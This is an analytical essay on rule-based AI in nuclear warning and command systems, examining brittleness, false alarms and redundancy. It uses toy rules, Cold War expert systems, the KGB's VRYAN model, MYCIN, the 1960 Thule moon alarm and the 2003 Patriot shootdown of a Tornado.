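# Rule-based AI in nuclear warning and communication: brittleness, rule updating and redundancy against false alarms

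## What rule-based AI is and where nuclear forces use it

A rule-based system is software that reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules written by people. It is one of the oldest forms of artificial intelligence, and nuclear forces adopted it early. During the Cold War, both the United States and the Soviet Union used it to process radar data, pass launch orders and aim missiles. Much of this software belongs to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the sensors, links, procedures and people that connect warning of an attack to a decision about launching nuclear weapons. A false warning of attack could lead a government to launch its own weapons, while a missed attack or a garbled order could leave it unable to respond to a real one.

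Most recent writing on AI and nuclear weapons concerns newer systems trained on data and tends to treat older, rule-based systems as already well understood. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, calls rule-based systems "predictable and transparent" but limited, because people must keep rewriting the rules. That description may well be right, but it is very general, and whether it holds depends on how such a system works.

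### Facts, rules and the inference engine

A rule-based system has a knowledge base, which stores facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies the rules to the facts. A fact is a statement the program currently treats as true, such as "satellite 2 reports a heat source at this position". A rule specifies an action to take when a condition is met. Engineers usually keep the engine separate from the knowledge base so they can change a rule without rewriting the program that runs it.

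Take a toy warning system with three rules. The numbers are invented.

- Rule 1: if a satellite reports a heat source above a set brightness for at least 20 seconds, record "possible launch".
- Rule 2: if "possible launch" is on record and a radar reports an object on a ballistic path from the same area, record "probable missile".
- Rule 3: if "probable missile" is on record and the predicted impact point lies on national territory, alert the duty officers.

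Suppose the knowledge base holds a single fact: a satellite has reported a sufficiently bright heat source for 25 seconds. The engine first compares every rule's condition with the stored facts, a step called matching. Only Rule 1's condition is met, so the engine fires Rule 1, which adds "possible launch" to the facts and completes one cycle. On the next cycle, the engine matches the rules against both facts. Half of Rule 2's condition is now met, so nothing fires until a radar report arrives. If one does, Rule 2 fires, and Rule 3 can follow once there is a predicted impact point. When several rules match at once, the engine chooses among them using a policy that people also write.

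An engineer can trace the resulting alert back through Rules 3, 2 and 1 to the satellite report, and the same facts always produce the same alert. But a rocket that burns for 18 seconds produces no output, and any other heat source that stays bright for 20 seconds counts as a possible launch, because nobody wrote a rule to exclude it.

A learned model gets its behaviour from patterns in data. To build one for the same job, engineers would collect recordings of launches and other heat sources, label them, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's many numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. No one would choose a figure such as 20 seconds. The finished model might handle the 18-second burn correctly because it resembles launches in the data, but none of the parameters would explain the answer, and the model can fail on events unlike those in its training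 data.

Rule-based AI ranges from expert systems, programs that use hundreds or thousands of rules to imitate a specialist's judgement, to ordinary software that compares a measurement with a threshold. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives aircraft autopilots and the feedback controls of nuclear power plants as examples, though few engineers today would call either AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, adopts a definition broad enough to include "classic AI" that now looks rudimentary. Its earliest example is the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an American air-defence network of the late 1950s whose computers correlated radar tracks of incoming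 bombers and directed fighters and missiles towards them.

Here, "rule-based" covers everything from a system with three thresholds to one with three thousand interacting rules, as it does in this literature. Such different systems fail in different ways and need different amounts of upkeep, so evidence about one kind does not necessarily apply to the other.

### From a heat signal to a launch order

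The Institute for Security and Technology's primer *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that American NC3 consists of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. A missile warning passes through only some of them.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust after launch, and software on the ground compares the signal with preset thresholds. Ground-based radars then pick up the missile in flight. According to Hruby and Miller, the upgraded American warning radars must track many objects at once, tell types of vehicle apart, and calculate where each object came from and where it will land. The operation is semi-automatic, and a trained crew makes the final check on validity. Infrared sensors and radars rely on different physics, so a disturbance that causes a false reading in one should not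 ordinarily cause one in the other. Confirmation by both is called dual phenomenology.

The data go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. Analysts there check whether the satellite detection is genuine, whether radar supports it, and whether the calculated trajectory and target are sound. If they judge the threat to be real, they pass the warning to military and political leaders; otherwise, it goes no further. Senior commanders and officials review the evidence and confer, but only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Once the president decides, software composes an authenticated message to the forces. Very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten fixed sites can reach submerged submarines, and relay aircraft can rebroadcast the order if an attack has destroyed ground stations.

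Hruby and Miller estimate that an attack by intercontinental ballistic missiles would leave about 15 minutes for a decision. The longer the sensors and analysts take, the less of that time the leader has, which is much of the reason for automating the early steps.

Russia arranges the steps differently. According to Hruby and Miller, an automated warning goes to the leadership when the detection system registers a launch. A human operator reports over a separate channel that the system has issued a warning, and can argue for blocking it as a suspected error. In the American system, the warning goes through an analyst before it reaches the leadership.

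Two kinds of error can occur anywhere along the chain. A false positive, or false alarm, is a warning of an attack that is not happening. A false negative, or miss, is a failure to warn of a real attack. Design choices that reduce one often increase the other. For example, raising the 20 seconds in Rule 1 to 40 would screen out more fires and flares, but also more short-burning rockets. Governments may also fear one error more than the other. Hruby and Miller mention studies that found Chinese concern about missing an attack and a desire to improve early warning for that reason.

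Published accounts differ on whether the American system needs detections from more than one sensor system to trigger an alert, which matters for false positives. Saltini and colleagues write that it triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hruby and Miller write that a satellite detection alone triggers an alert at NORAD, and analysts then look for confirmation from radar. Both can be true if "alert" means a message to the national command centres in the first account and a call to the analysts' attention in the second. But neither account makes clear whether the two-sensor requirement is a rule in software, a procedure that people follow, or both. People under pressure can set aside a procedure more easily than a rule in software, but they can also notice when the procedure does not fit the case.

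### What the public record supports

The literature credits rules with five main jobs in NC3: combining data from several sensors (sensor fusion), identifying launches and trajectories, routing messages, transmitting orders, and targeting. The most careful attempt to grade the evidence is a matrix by McDonnell and colleagues, who attach a probability term to most entries and give their sources in endnotes. In their scale "likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certainly" 95–99%. These are the entries that bear most directly on rules:

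| Function | Grade given by McDonnell and colleagues | Evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion for warning, United States | Definitely implemented | An author's visit to the Cape Cod warning radar in January 2014 |
| Transmission of emergency action messages, United States | Implemented | A military news item of March 2020 about a new building |
| Transmission of launch orders, Russia | Almost certainly in use | A 2003 book by Valeriy Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer |
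| Quick retargeting of missiles, Russia | Almost certainly implemented | The same book |
| Command of land-based missiles, China | Almost certainly implemented | A 2019 report by the scholar Fiona Cunningham |
| Retargeting of spare missiles, United States | Likely being pursued | An academic article, and the comment that it would be a logical feature of a new missile |

The Russian retargeting entry is the most concrete. Yarynich described a system called Signal-A, in which each launcher stores several flight plans. The launch order carries a plan number, and the equipment uses a simple if-then rule to select the matching flight path within 10 to 15 seconds. Yarynich had knowledge of the service, but the description is more than twenty years old.

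The evidence for American sensor fusion is also first-hand, but it comes from one visit to one radar, and outsiders cannot check it. SIPRI states that missile-warning systems rely on rule-based AI to identify launches and trajectories and to send the results to human operators, but it cites the CNA study for this, so it adds no independent evidence. The radars' published requirements better support the claim about trajectory identification, since the United States bought the radars partly to calculate launch and impact points.

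The evidence is weakest for message routing. SIPRI writes that rule-based AI helps to create robust communications pathways, again citing the CNA matrix. The matrix has a row for automated and adaptive routing, but its American entry concerns the transmission of emergency messages. Rerouting around damage is listed separately, as a possible use of machine learning. Hruby and Miller also describe automatic selection of the best path as a future capability; when they wrote, the usual method was to keep space, air and land routes available in parallel. These sources therefore support the claim that sending is automated, but they give much less reason to think that rule-based systems already choose the route.

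The evidence on targeting is broader but less detailed. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a European Leadership Network report, Saltini (2023) writes that both Cold War powers automated parts of missile targeting and guidance and the planning of launch orders. She adds that both governments came to recognise how prone automated warning was to false alarms, and kept people in the chain to verify the data.

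Secrecy limits all of these works, as their writers acknowledge. Hruby and Miller describe most of the applications in their paper as hypothesized from general knowledge of AI and nuclear systems. Saltini and colleagues write that much of NC3 is classified and that they have "connected the dots" from open sources. It is reasonable to conclude that nuclear forces use rules for data fusion, identification, order transmission and some targeting. Far less is public about the rules themselves in systems now in service: their thresholds, their number, how often engineers revise them and how often they give a wrong answer.

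### Three claims to test

Some experts expect nuclear-armed states to stay with rule-based AI because the consequences of failure are so grave. SIPRI cites Hruby and Miller for this view, and they took it from an article by Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green. The expectation makes sense only if rule-based AI is the safer choice, which depends on claims that these works mostly assert with little evidence.

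Rules are predictable and transparent in the sense that the toy system shows, where identical facts give identical outputs and anyone with access to the rules can trace a conclusion. Hruby and Miller claim only that such systems perform reliably "for a well-defined set of conditions" and fail when they meet a condition for which no rule exists. Saltini similarly finds them less reliable in complex and uncertain situations. A program can follow its rules exactly and still surprise its operators when it receives an input its programmers did not foresee. Nuclear warning requires predictable behavior in those cases, and reading the code does not establish it.

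Another claim is that redundancy, meaning more than one component, check or path for the same function, reduces false alarms and misread messages. The American two-sensor requirement is the leading example. Participants in exercises that the European Leadership Network ran for Saltini's project also stressed the value of separate warning systems that do not all draw on the same AI data sources. The benefit depends on the checks being independent, meaning that an error in one does not change the chance of an error in another. Saltini and colleagues call the American sensor systems independent, but sensors that rely on different physics may still share computers, procedures or crews.

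The claim about upkeep has the weakest support of the three. SIPRI writes that rules "require continuous and extensive updates" to adapt to new situations, and cites Hruby and Miller's paper and a 2023 blog post by DataCamp, a company that sells online courses in data skills. But the limitation that Hruby and Miller identify is the intense labour needed to create the rules, which does not show how much work is needed to update them. A small set of thresholds tied to the physics of rocket exhaust might need little attention for years, while a large expert system might need updates every week. Finding out which is closer to the truth for nuclear warning would require maintenance records from long-running rule sets, showing how many rules changed each year, how many hours the changes took and what errors they introduced.

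## How a warning rule turns reports into an alert

The rules in today's nuclear warning systems are secret, but surviving papers describe at least part of how two Cold War designs got from input to alert. One was an American expert system that applied if-then rules to intelligence reports. The other was a Soviet computer model that expressed the balance of power between the superpowers as a single number. Both were meant for strategic warning, which means looking for signs, days or months ahead, that an adversary is preparing to attack. Neither took signals directly from satellites or radars.

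### Reports, indicators and the blackboard

In *An Expert System for Indications & Warning Analysis* (1983), Lenat, Clarkson and Kiremidjian described a program for an analyst who reads hundreds of reports a day and must predict where and when a war might start. They built it at the defence contractor ESL with the help of current and former analysts. Their published examples use two fictitious countries, Upper and Lower X. The program had 60 rules and 170 other frames. A frame is a record with labelled slots, such as the place, time and source of a report. Frames also hold general knowledge, so a rule about tracked vehicles responds to a report that mentions only tanks.

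A companion paper on battlefield warning, Kiremidjian, Clarkson and Lenat's *Expert System for Tactical Indications and Warning (I&W) Analysis*, gives a filled-in example, a report of road and bridge repairs near the front. Each kind of source has a certainty on a scale from 0 to 100: 80 for imagery, 50 for prisoners of war and 30 for refugees. The paper cites no record of how often such sources had been right, so the figures are best read as judgements.

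Analysts usually combine reports into indicators before drawing a conclusion about enemy intentions. Indicators are classes of activity that signal a change in the threat, much as a doctor combines three days of temperature readings into "fever slowly increasing". The program does this on a blackboard, a shared data structure that every rule can read and add to. The blackboard is organized by time, in days, and by level of abstraction, with single reports at the bottom, indicators above them and general states such as "full readiness" at the top. When a rule fires, it adds its conclusion to the blackboard for other rules to use. Once no more rules fire, the program takes the next report.

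If a barracks is suddenly empty, a report of troops moving to a nearby staging area should follow within a day, so one rule posts that movement one day ahead and tags it as a prediction. Other rules infer earlier events. If troops are on a train, some barracks probably emptied a few days earlier, even if nobody reported it. Lenat and colleagues wanted these inferred entries because intelligence has many gaps, but the entries also let the program build on its own guesses.

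The rule for the indicator "ground forces assembling" limits that risk. It requires at least six reports in four days that troops are preparing to leave their usual base, and at least five must be real reports, not predictions. At least four of the reports must involve more than 500 troops with air defences. An indicator of civilian preparedness must already be active. If all this holds, the rule activates its own indicator for at least six days and posts predicted troop movements for the next four days.

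An exact threshold, such as five real reports rather than four, is hard to justify. The program therefore gives each rule a strong and a weak set of conditions and runs the whole rule set twice, on separate blackboards. For one rule, the strong version required six reports in six days and the weak version two in one day. If both runs reach the same high-level prediction at about the same time, Lenat and colleagues consider it more likely to be correct. If the runs differ on something important, the program lists the conditions responsible, so intelligence planners know what to look for next. This is a sensible test of whether a conclusion depends on the exact thresholds, but it cannot reveal a mistake that both versions share.

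The software described so far was working. It handled 30 reports a minute on a Xerox workstation, which was so fast that its builders slowed it down for demonstrations. They called it "little more than a prototype" and published no figures on how often its predictions were right. The battlefield system was only a proposal. Kiremidjian and colleagues had not yet interviewed experts for it, settled its report formats or worked out how sensor data would enter it automatically.

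### One rule applied to two armies

The battlefield paper gives a sample rule for the likely deployment of nuclear weapons. If observers have seen all nine of the rule's conditions in one division's sector within the last six hours, the rule activates the indicator "Enemy is likely to use NBC weapons in next 24 hours", where NBC stands for nuclear, biological and chemical. The rule assigns this a probability of 50% if the enemy has not used such weapons before and 90% if it has.

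The table applies the rule to two invented forces. Force A is preparing to use nuclear weapons. Force B has no such plan and is digging in because it fears a nuclear attack.

| Condition | Force A, preparing to attack | Force B, fearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| Units are dispersing | Yes, to survive retaliation | Yes, to survive the attack |
| Troops are digging in and fortifying positions | Yes | Yes |
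| Medical units and transports increase | Yes | Yes |
| Decontamination equipment is present | Yes, to cross contaminated ground | Yes, to deal with fallout |
| Soldiers carry protective equipment | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical or nuclear ammunition or delivery means are observed | Yes, warheads have left storage | No |
| Special, secure communications increase | Yes, for release orders | Yes, for warnings and instructions |
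| Weather-related or target-finding activity increases | Yes, to choose targets | Yes, to forecast fallout |
| Wind and weather favour use | Yes | Yes, on the same day |
| **Result** | **Indicator active at 50%** | **No alert** |

The rule gets both cases right only because of the sixth condition. If Force A moves its warheads at night and nobody sees them, the program has the same eight facts about both forces and raises no alert for either. It also cannot distinguish a search that found nothing from no search at all, unless someone has written separate entries for the two.

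By contrast, if a refugee mistakes an ordinary truck in Force B's sector for a missile carrier, all nine conditions hold and the indicator becomes active. An accurate report can also cause a false alarm, because the condition it meets covers means of delivery as well as ammunition, and many guns and rocket launchers of the period could fire both conventional and nuclear rounds. A frightened army that brings up its artillery might satisfy the rule with no nuclear warheads nearby.

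Source certainties could reduce this error. Kiremidjian and colleagues allow each condition its own certainty but do not say how to combine them. A common method at the time was to multiply the lowest certainty among the conditions by the rule's own certainty. If the ammunition report is the least certain condition, the 50% alert falls to 40% when the report comes from imagery and to 15% when it comes from a refugee, but someone still has to decide whether 15% is enough to act on.

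Strong and weak conditions would probably help more. Suppose the strong version of the rule requires all nine observations and the weak version omits the sixth, a report of ammunition or launchers. If only that report is missing, the weak version raises the indicator for both forces and the strong version raises it for neither. The program would then identify the missing observation, and a commander could send reconnaissance to look for it. This would not work if the weak version had instead relaxed another condition, such as the one about the wind.

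The other eight conditions do little to distinguish the two forces, but each adds a chance of missing an attack. If observers had a 90% chance of seeing each of Force A's nine signs within six hours, and the sightings were independent, they would see all nine only about 39% of the time. The rule would also miss any force that attacked without digging in.

Whether 50% is the correct probability also depends on facts that the rule does not contain. For example, 100 forces might meet the eight shared conditions, with 5 preparing to attack and 95 afraid. If observers report nuclear ammunition or launchers for 90% of the forces preparing to attack and 10% of the frightened ones, the rule will fire on average for 4.5 forces that are preparing and 9.5 that are not. The correct probability is then about 32%, but the rule gives 50%. If such reports arise for only 2% of the frightened forces, the rule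 still gives 50%, but the correct probability is about 70%.

A commander also cannot tell from the alert which kind of weapon to expect. Decontamination equipment and a favourable wind are at least as consistent with a chemical attack as with a nuclear one. After an earlier gas attack, the rule would give 90%, which a commander could easily misread as the probability of nuclear use.

### The KGB's single number

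The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built its model on a different principle. The main account of it is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The United States declassified most of the report in 2015. The model was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", which many writers shorten to RYAN.

According to the Advisory Board, the KGB put the model into operation in 1979. It used 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, including classified figures on the Soviet budget, labour force and currency reserves. The model set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. Its experts considered a Soviet score of 70 desirable, 60 safe and 40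 critical. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

If the figure fell below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of that point, but the deletions make it unclear who claimed this. The Advisory Board found no evidence that the model was tied to military plans, and could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee.

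The report gives neither the individual weights nor the method of combining them. The simplest method would be a weighted sum, and the result could then depend heavily on the weights. In an invented example, the Soviet Union scores 80 for heavy industry, 90 for armed forces and 20 for electronics, and the United States scores 100 for each. Weights of 40%, 40% and 20% give the Soviet Union a total of 72, above the desirable level. Weights of 20%, 30% and 50% give 53, below the safe level. Weights of 10%, 15% and 75% give 36.5, which puts the country in critical danger even though only the weights have changed. The choice of weights could depend on whether the person setting them thought wars were won mainly by heavy industry and manpower or by electronics.

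VRYAN measured relative strength, which does not show whether a country intends to attack. KGB analysts treated a low score as a warning because they assumed that the United States might be inclined to strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. This assumption was larger than those behind the weights, and new data on budgets or missiles could not correct it, because none of that data measured American intentions. There was some historical evidence against it, since the United States had been the only nuclear power until 1949 and had not attacked. Soviet analysts could have replied that the early American arsenal was too small to be decisive.

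*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a monograph published by the CIA, traces Soviet fears partly to memories of the German surprise attack of 1941. The Advisory Board suspected that a seemingly scientific model would appeal to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

### Signs of an attack

The name RYAN also refers to a KGB programme for collecting signs of American preparations for war. The programme's lists contain observable events, while the model's reported inputs were measures of national power. Many accounts confuse the two, but the available documents do not show that the lists were used as inputs to the model.

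The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) listed signs such as unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials working on Sundays and former presidents arriving in Washington. Two years later the Stasi, the East German security ministry, counted 292 indicators in the catalogue and covered 226 of them (77%) to varying degrees. Its *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) shows that it had not yet chosen the "key indicators" that deserved most weight.

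Some entries count opposite events as signs of the same thing. The Stasi's proposed additions include both a halt and a sharp increase in visits to East Berlin by American, British and French soldiers. This is defensible, since any departure from routine may mean something, and the Stasi stressed the need to know what was normal. But another proposed sign was that an enemy intelligence service kept to its usual routine when other events should have made it busier. With entries like these, almost any behaviour could add to the evidence for an attack.

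*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks with Major General Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, who warned against being misled by the large number of indicators. About a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack would not have to trigger every indicator. He wanted the list to include only steps that an attacker could not do without, a standard the nine-condition American rule would not meet.

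The KGB catalogue also lists American troops being issued protective gear against weapons of mass destruction. The American sample rule has nearly the same condition for enemy soldiers. If both sides had relied on such signs, one army's precautions could have increased the other's fears and led it to take its own precautions.

Historians disagree about how much of RYAN ever worked. Fischer writes that a KGB computer program produced an estimate in early 1981 that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War, though his source is a newspaper article. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, argues from Stasi files that RYAN began in 1979 as a trial of computers in intelligence analysis, started to become operational only in 1984 and may never have worked fully. The 1986 Stasi report partly supports this, since it lists a plan for using computers among the tasks still to be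 done, though the plan concerns East Germany's part of the work. The KGB may have run a model of the balance of power for years while the collection of warning signs remained unfinished. The Soviet files that could settle this are still closed.

### What tracing and testing can establish

Like the toy system with three rules, the American prototype should always give the same output for the same input, so after a false alarm investigators could replay the saved reports in sequence and see how the alert formed. But the input includes everything already on the blackboard, so the same report may change nothing at one time and activate an indicator at another. An operator who sees only the latest report may find its effect hard to predict.

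Tracing was also easy in the prototype. An analyst could point to any entry on the blackboard and see the rules behind it in simplified English. Pointing to a condition highlighted the reports that had satisfied it. Each rule's frame recorded its creator and creation date, so an analyst could see whom to ask about a doubtful threshold. A weighted model is less traceable. Its operators could in principle break down a fall from 47 to 45 into changes in thousands of elements, but few readers could judge whether the result made sense.

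People can also test a single rule thoroughly. Nine conditions that are either met or not give 512 combinations, and accounting for earlier use doubles that to 1,024. A computer can try them all in moments. Exactly two should activate the indicator, one at 50% and one at 90%. Testing a whole rule set is harder because every rule posts entries that other rules may use, so changing one rule can alter what the others conclude. Kiremidjian and colleagues describe rules as independent pieces that people can change without affecting the rest, but this is true only of the rules' text.

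A perfect result on all 1,024 cases would show that the program applies the rule as written, but not that armies behave as the rule assumes. Testing that assumption would require comparing the rule with real events, including cases in which the signs appeared and no attack followed. Analysts could do this for the rule about empty barracks, because armies move troops often enough in peacetime to count how many times a movement followed within a day of the barracks emptying. They could study past wars for signs of chemical attack. There are no cases to count for nuclear weapons on a battlefield, and Kiremidjian and colleagues accept that analysts would have to rely largely on expert judgement about hypothetical enemy tactics. Because the rule is open to inspection, a second expert can at least see, and object, that eight of its nine conditions also describe a frightened army.

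## Why rules fail outside the conditions they were written for

Rule-based systems can fail when they meet conditions that no rule covers, which is the cause Hruby and Miller identify. They can also fail when a rule fires on a case its author never considered, when two sensible rules combine badly, or when a stored fact goes out of date. Software can detect some of these failures, but others look just like normal operation.

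### Gaps, wrong matches, bad interactions and stale facts

The toy warning system with the 20-second rule can fail in all four ways. The rocket that burns for only 18 seconds falls into a gap in the rules. If the engineers had added a default rule, the program could report an event it cannot classify. Without one, it reports nothing, and the duty officers see the same display as when there has been no launch.

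Rule 1 wrongly matches a burning gas pipeline that stays bright long enough. The fire does meet the rule's condition, but the rule's author mistakenly assumed that only rockets would.

Bad interactions are harder to spot because each rule looks sensible alone. Suppose engineers add a rule that deletes "possible launch" if no radar report arrives within five minutes, so that old alarms do not pile up. Another team adds a rule that holds back a radar's reports for six minutes after a restart, while the radar calibrates. If the satellite detects a missile just as the radar restarts, the deletion rule removes the satellite's warning a minute before the radar's confirmation becomes available. Rule 2 requires both, so it never fires, and the system misses a real attack.

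An outdated fact can make the system miss an attack even if every rule is right. Rule 3 alerts the officers only when the predicted impact point lies on national territory, so the knowledge base needs a map. If the government builds a base on a newly acquired island and nobody updates the map, a missile aimed at the base raises no alert.

### What a rule leaves unsaid

Many rule-based programs treat a statement as false if they have not recorded it and cannot derive it. Computer scientists call this the closed-world assumption. It works well for airline bookings because the airline creates every booking itself, so a passenger with no record on a flight has no seat. Missile launches, however, can happen without a warning system recording them. As with the battlefield rule on nuclear weapons, a missing report may mean only that nobody was looking.

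Engineers can avoid the assumption by letting each fact be true, false or unknown, but they then have to write rules for the unknowns, and there may be many. A system that waits for every unknown to be resolved may never raise an alarm, while one that alerts on unknowns will raise an alarm whenever a sensor breaks.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, used the term "qualification problem" for the related difficulty that nobody can list all the exceptions to a rule about the everyday world. Adding "unless the source is a burning pipeline" would make Rule 1 more accurate, but the rule would also need exceptions for forest fires, sunlight reflected from clouds and test signals that a technician forgot to switch off. These exceptions would need their own exceptions, because someone could launch a missile from behind a forest fire.

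Programmers usually write down the exceptions they know and let the rule apply "unless something abnormal is on record". Under the closed-world assumption, an exception that nobody thought of counts as absent. McCarthy notes in *Concepts of Logical AI* that a person decides which phenomena to take into account before anyone builds the formal theory. The program can reason only about the phenomena that person included.

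### MYCIN and the cholera patient

MYCIN, a 1970s program, advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about symptoms, laboratory results and suspected organisms, and recommended antibiotics. It accepted only single words or standard phrases as answers. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists who had to work in the same way.

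He nevertheless called such programs brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations. His example was a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended.

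MYCIN's wrong match for a cholera patient hid a gap in its rules. It had no advice about replacing the fluids the patient loses, which is the urgent part of the treatment. If it had found no rule for cholera at all, the physician would have known to look elsewhere. Instead, it matched an organism to a drug and produced a recommendation that looked complete.

MYCIN lacked the common-sense knowledge that a treatment has to work before the patient dies. It could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death. The doctors who supplied its rules had thought about the effects of each treatment, but only their conclusions went into the program. In the lecture's *Common Sense Knowledge* section, McCarthy adds that the AI systems he knew could not handle simultaneous events, such as a drug killing bacteria while the body loses fluid.

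Adding the rule "if the patient has cholera, replace fluids" would fix this case, but it wouldn't help with the next fast-moving disease. McCarthy doubted that if-then rules could adequately represent common-sense facts, because each rule ties a fact to one procedure. A person who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid one or explain one, while a rule-based program may need a separate rule for each use.

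MYCIN could flag some of its gaps. If a user typed the name of a new bacterium, it returned "unrecognized response". McCarthy mentions the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease, which scientists came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. A doctor who typed that name would learn that the program's knowledge was out of date, but MYCIN would give no warning if the doctor did not suspect the disease. It also missed contradictions that any layperson would notice. *Man and Machine* (Ahuja, 2013) retells a story in which McCarthy described a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test performed during pregnancy, and MYCIN accepted it.

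These examples come from a critic's tests rather than records of harm to patients, so they show that such failures are possible but not how often they would occur. McCarthy also expected a physician to know that cholera patients need more than antibiotics, and he thought MYCIN did reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood its limits. A warning crew may find it harder to supply the missing knowledge, because few people have seen a real missile attack on their screens.

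### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960 an American radar station at Thule, in Greenland, reported the rising moon as a missile attack. Thule was the first site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) and had been in initial operation for less than a week. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, four fixed radars each sent out two fans of pulses, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile from the Soviet Union would pass through both fans, and computers would estimate its path from the direction, distance and speed of the echoes.

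In its November 1957 requirement, the Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The list, as Ray summarises it, did not include the moon. Thule also lacked a tracking radar, which planners had wanted partly to reduce false alarms. A spending ceiling had delayed the radar, which was not finished until July 1961.

The radars had an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles, about 4,600 km, and an echo from that distance returns in about 0.03 seconds. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, echoes from the moon took 2.6 seconds but looked exactly like echoes from much nearer missiles. The radar probably timed each echo from its most recent pulse. If it sent a pulse every 0.035 seconds, it would have sent another 74 pulses by the time an echo came back from the moon, the last of them 0.01 seconds before the echo arrived. A computer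 that timed the echo from that last pulse would place the object about 1,500 km away.

The signals set off alarm level five, the highest, at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado. Ahuja quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie as saying that level five meant a 99.9% likelihood of attack. That figure could be right only if the designers had considered every other likely cause of such echoes, and Wright (2015) points out in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that nobody had considered this one.

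NORAD treated the alarm as false, which Ray attributes to the lack of any impact predictions. The timing was also wrong for a missile. The moon took 20 minutes to move from the lower fan to the upper one, while planners expected a missile's whole flight to last between 33 and 46 minutes. The radar's computers had no information about the travels of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, but NORAD's deputy commander, Roy Slemon, knew he was in New York and, according to MacKenzie, thought an attack unlikely for that reason.

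Wright notes that accounts of the mood at NORAD range from calm checking to panic, but the outcome is better documented. In *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department, Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues agree with Ray that NORAD treated the alarm as false, and add that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, did too.

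The Thule alarm probably occurred because the echoes wrongly matched a rule, but one witness account suggests otherwise. In the memoir *BMEWS*, McManus (1996), a technician who worked at the site, writes that the echoes' angles and speeds did not fit the computer's model of a threat, and that the number of echoes overwhelmed the system. If so, the designers had written no adequate rule for large numbers of echoes that did not fit the model. The memoir may be unreliable on details, because McManus also writes that the doors of Cheyenne Mountain closed during the alarm, whereas Ray places NORAD's combat centre at Ent Air Force Base at the time. A top-level alarm is easier to explain if the echoes met at least some of the threat criteria. The absence of impact points suggests that they did not meet all the criteria for a missile's path.

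McManus describes the repair, a device called the Moon Gater that changed the receivers' frequency every 1.5 seconds. The moon's echo took 2.6 seconds to return, so it would always arrive after at least one change and the receivers would ignore it. An echo from a missile would nearly always arrive before the next change. The device left the receivers slightly out of tune, and operators switched it on when they expected the moon to rise in a radar's sector.

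Ray reports further false alarms from vehicles near the antennas and from signal generators that technicians used for maintenance. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms in both fans at Thule and at a second station in Alaska, until engineers installed a modification in July 1961. Satellites were a surprising omission from the original list, since the launch of Sputnik had persuaded the Air Force to build the system. But the number of objects in orbit had grown since 1957, so the designers' assumptions about the sky were also going out of date. In nine months the operators had discovered four causes of false alarms that were missing from the requirement, each only after it had set off an alarm.

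### Patriot batteries in 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, makes it possible to follow the error from software to launch:

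1. The Tornado began its descent, following the published speed and height procedures for the base.
2. Its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions.
3. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. It received no reply.
4. The crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them.
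5. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they fired.

This match was wrong. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry board concluded that they should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria could have missed a missile that nobody knew Iraq had, but the board's preference is reasonable when friendly aircraft pass overhead every day.

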